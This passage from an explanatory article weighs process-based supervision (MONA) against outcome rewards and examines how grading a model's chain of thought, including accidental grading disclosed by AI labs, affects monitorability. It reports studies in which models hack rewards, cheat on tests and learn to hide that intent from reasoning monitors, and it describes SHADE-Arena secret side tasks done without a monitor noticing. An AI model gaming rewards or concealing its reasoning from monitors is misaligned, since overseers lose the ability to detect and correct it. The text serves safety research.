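Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging a plan is easier than making one, so the overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. The agent can also explain why a step is worthwhile. The overseer's approval is needed only during training, so the overseer can spend much longer on it than would be practical after deployment. Approval could also come from a research team or a prediction market. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest using AI systems to help people understand the steps.

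These replies have drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that inviting explanations makes single-step hacking more likely, and Byrnes expects the explanations to gradually become manipulative. A prediction market can reintroduce outcomes indirectly. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality, predict a high reward and so raise the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why.

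Byrnes nevertheless accepts that the proposal solves the problem it was designed for, which is that developers might unknowingly reinforce small acts of power-seeking during training until they become large ones. He agrees with Karnofsky that learning to make proposals look better than they are is much less dangerous.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much process supervision achieves. Byrnes thinks a capable AI would probably still develop preferences about the long-term future, because predicting the consequences of a proposal helps it predict the auditor's verdict. Such preferences could cause no visible harm in training but lead to dangerous behaviour in a new situation. Karnofsky considers this possible but noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, not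 that an agent will never attempt it.

### Would such systems be good enough to use?

Even if process-based supervision works as intended, developers might not adopt it, because it could prevent a model from learning good strategies that overseers don't recognise. The standard example is move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, and people recognised that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

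Alignment researchers argue that this drawback is sometimes worth accepting. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. With a flawed reward, a strange strategy that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which.

An agent trained with MONA also isn't limited to copying its overseer. Suppose the approval for each step equals the future reward that an expert would earn after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent will do at least as well as the expert if it always chooses the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. That step may be better than the one the expert would have picked. But the proof assumes that the approval is accurate, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the overseer's expectations are mistaken.

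Byrnes expects the alignment tax to be very high for the systems that matter most, possibly so high that those systems couldn't do anything significant. He thinks getting things done depends on reasoning that others find hard to follow, and that auditing discourages such reasoning. He grants that the tax might have been zero or negative for the AI of 2023, which would fit what Lightman and colleagues found. His argument assumes that future systems will learn somewhat as human brains do, and he warns that it may not apply to language models.

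The experiments so far provide little evidence about how much performance MONA sacrifices. MONA agents wrote better programs than ordinary agents, but the researchers had designed the task so that agents could earn more reward by hacking. Measuring the loss would require a realistic task on which ordinary outcome training works well, and Farquhar and colleagues leave realistic settings to future work. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it.

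Ought anticipated that process-based systems could struggle commercially. A developer can start with well-understood parts, then train the whole system to improve one overall measure. This almost always improves the system by that measure, but its parts gradually lose the meaning that let people check them. Stuhlmüller and Byun noted that end-to-end training had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. They didn't think process-based systems had to win everywhere, but hoped people would choose them for the most important uses if outcome-based systems began to cause trouble. People could do that only if researchers had already learned how to make process-based systems work well enough.

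## Does rewarding the written reasoning make it less trustworthy?

Supervising a model's process can mean scoring the reasoning it writes, and many safety researchers oppose that because they want to read the chain of thought for signs of trouble. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning reads, the model can learn to write whatever scores well, and the text then stops being good evidence of what the model is doing.

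*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can help detect misbehaviour. On hard tasks, the model may need to write its reasoning out, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers and a long series of dependent steps has to go through the written text at some point. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, and some have written that they were about to exploit a flaw in their tests. A second model can read this text and flag suspicious cases. A model's *monitorability* is how well such a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning.

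Outcome rewards don't directly train the reasoning to do anything except lead to a good result, so it can contain things that training would penalise in the final output.

### How a score on the reasoning can hide a problem

Suppose a coding model can cheat on its tests. In a group of four rollouts, two make honest attempts and fail, and two cheat and pass. Only one of the cheating rollouts mentions the cheat in its reasoning, and the developer deducts one point for the mention.

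| Rollout | Reward from tests | Advantage, tests only | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |

Both rewards teach the model to cheat. When the reward depends on the tests alone, a monitor might still catch the cheating that the model mentions, but with the penalty added, training reinforces only the cheating that the monitor can't detect.

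Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor that reads its reasoning improved its behaviour at first. With too much of this training, however, the model learned to hide its intent and continued to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

### Which choice was the cautious one?

Safety researchers have disagreed about process-based training. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, recalls that many people at OpenAI wanted to avoid it for safety reasons, because it would put pressure on the chain of thought. Shah estimates that perhaps five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind favoured it, also for safety reasons. Shah supports it and worked on MONA. Shah thinks the choice matters most on long, loosely defined tasks, and that outcome rewards are acceptable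 on short tasks with checkable answers.

Supporters of process-based training feared that a model rewarded for results would find harmful ways to get them, while opponents feared that process-based training would take away their best way of noticing such behavior.

In principle, a developer could address both concerns by using MONA to score each action and leaving the reasoning before it ungraded.

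Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that some forms of process supervision, which grades the reasoning itself, could make models much safer. If so, they think a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

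### Grading by accident

Developers have sometimes graded the reasoning by accident. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given its reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected tasks that involved operating graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and maths environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

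In Anthropic's tests, replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on maths problems, so the model probably wasn't relying on a hidden code in the exact wording. But on SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, its success rate in transcripts with long reasoning was about 3.8%, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Neither result shows what the error did, because Mythos Preview differs from earlier models in many other ways.

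This was at least Anthropic's second such accident, as the safety organisation Redwood Research pointed out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. For an error that affects one input in 10,000, the chance is about 1%. Redwood suggests an automatic test that could find rarer errors by changing only the reasoning in a rollout and checking whether the reward changes.

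In May 2026, OpenAI similarly disclosed that some of its graders, which are language models that score rollouts, had been able to read the chain of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which such a grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI discovered this when it ran a new system for detecting such grading on past training runs. It concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

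OpenAI let outsiders examine its evidence before publication, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) describes what that evidence was:

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores.
- A monitorability score stayed roughly constant during the affected training. When OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, the score was again unaffected. OpenAI didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
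- In separate experiments, grading the reasoning didn't change the properties that the researchers measured. All but one of these experiments graded more samples than the training of any affected model had.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines the monitorability score as the share of cases with a given property that a monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without that property that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the first group and clears 90% of the second would score 0.72.

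Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large, obvious effect on monitorability but can't rule out a small effect on something rare and important.

One reason is that the comparison of graders wasn't very sensitive. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that hadn't seen it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. If those last two disagree 3% of the time, OpenAI couldn't have detected a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

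Redwood also gives a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those rollouts. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. A monitor would probably still notice if the model planned something harmful, but developers would have lost an early sign that its goals were bad. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this sort.

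In this case, the grader would penalise about 15 rollouts per million (0.1% of 1.5%), not the 150 Redwood gives. Redwood argues that OpenAI's training runs may be so large that even a tiny fraction of one involves more training than almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines. The corrected figure weakens this argument, but outsiders can't tell by how much because OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret.

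### Outcome rewards don't guarantee honest reasoning

Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because other parts of training might affect the reasoning more. For example, Anthropic says Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

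Grading only the output can also change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The first is spillover, in which a model that learns to make its outputs look acceptable may start to do the same in its reasoning, because the same network writes both. The second works through credit assignment. If acceptable-looking reasoning tends to lead to acceptable-looking outputs, an outcome reward reinforces that reasoning even though no grader reads it.

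Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, and that spillover contributes more to this difference than the accidental grading does. Scoring only a model's actions, as MONA could, would therefore not fully protect the reasoning.

Reasoning can also fail to reveal misbehaviour when the outcome reward is wrong. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions:

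| Task | What the instructions called for | What earned the reward | Share of rollouts exploiting the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding it | 100% |
| Scoring two responses that people liked equally | Equal scores | Favouring the response from a Gemini model | 93–100% |
| Programming | Passing all the tests | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% |

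On average, the models exploited the wrong reward in 87% of rollouts, while models trained on the correct reward behaved in these ways 5% of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploiting rollouts. On the writing task, for instance, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then exceeded it. Removing the limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted an explicit instruction, didn't make the exploitation easier to detect on average.

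Yan and Hewitt don't compare how visible the same exploit was before and after training, so the low detection rate doesn't by itself show that training removed useful information. The evidence of a loss is clearer in some of the programming runs, where the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

The researchers then made the reasoning more revealing without grading it. They asked another model to infer what the reward favoured from a sample of high- and low-scoring rollouts. They restarted training and added this description to the prompt for half of the rollouts, but left it out when updating the model. The model learned to mention what the reward favoured even without the description, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, especially on the response-scoring task.

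Even a correct outcome reward doesn't ensure that a model uses its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles, and measured two properties:

- *Causal importance* is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short at each point, make the model answer, and see how much the probability of its original answer changes.
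- *Sufficiency* is whether the reasoning is enough to determine the answer. A second model should give the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also has the question.

Training lowered causal importance on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. The written reasoning on these tasks is probably poor evidence of how the model finds its answers.

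Other experiments found that outcome training often makes reasoning more informative at first, though the effect depends heavily on the training data. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models on several kinds of data and used the same type of monitorability score as OpenAI. Training on maths alone raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but later scores were 0.04 below that peak. Training on a mixture of maths, code, science and instruction-following tasks raised it by 0.15 early on and by another 0.09 later.

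Monitorability can also fall for reasons that may be unrelated to rewards. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), press reports linked this to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed it.

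### Scoring steps for correctness or for looking harmless

Rewarding correct steps may be less risky than rewarding steps that look harmless. In the algebra problem, sound working also makes the right answer more likely, so a step reward and an answer check tend to favour the same text. In the cheating example, the penalty and the tests conflict, but the model can satisfy both by continuing to cheat without mentioning it. Yan and Hewitt cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) as evidence that such a conflict can lead a model to obscure its reasoning.

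If conflict is the main cause, scoring for correctness is safe only when the outcome reward is accurate. A judge scoring the coding model's reasoning for correctness would give a low score to a plan to cheat on the tests, because such a plan isn't a valid solution. The model would then have the same incentive as before to cheat without saying so.

A scorer can also give a high reward to a step that is plausible but wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained with such a scorer may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. It was easy to notice when maths policies earned high process rewards for writing "Thank you.", but a subtle mistake in a convincing derivation would be much harder to spot.

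Yu and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence about rewarding the quality of reasoning. They combined the outcome reward with a second reward, for either the reasoning's sufficiency or its causal importance. Each of these generally improved both properties and left accuracy about the same. The gains in sufficiency remained when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the reasoning, so the model wasn't just copying the question to earn the reward.

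The experiment doesn't directly test rewarding correct steps, since reasoning can be sufficient even if it leaves out necessary steps. It also didn't involve any misbehaviour the model could gain from hiding, so it doesn't show whether these rewards would keep a cheating model's reasoning honest.

Monte-Carlo step rewards don't directly push the reasoning to look correct or harmless. But if the final check accepts a cheat, they credit the steps that led to it, whether or not the reasoning mentions the cheat.
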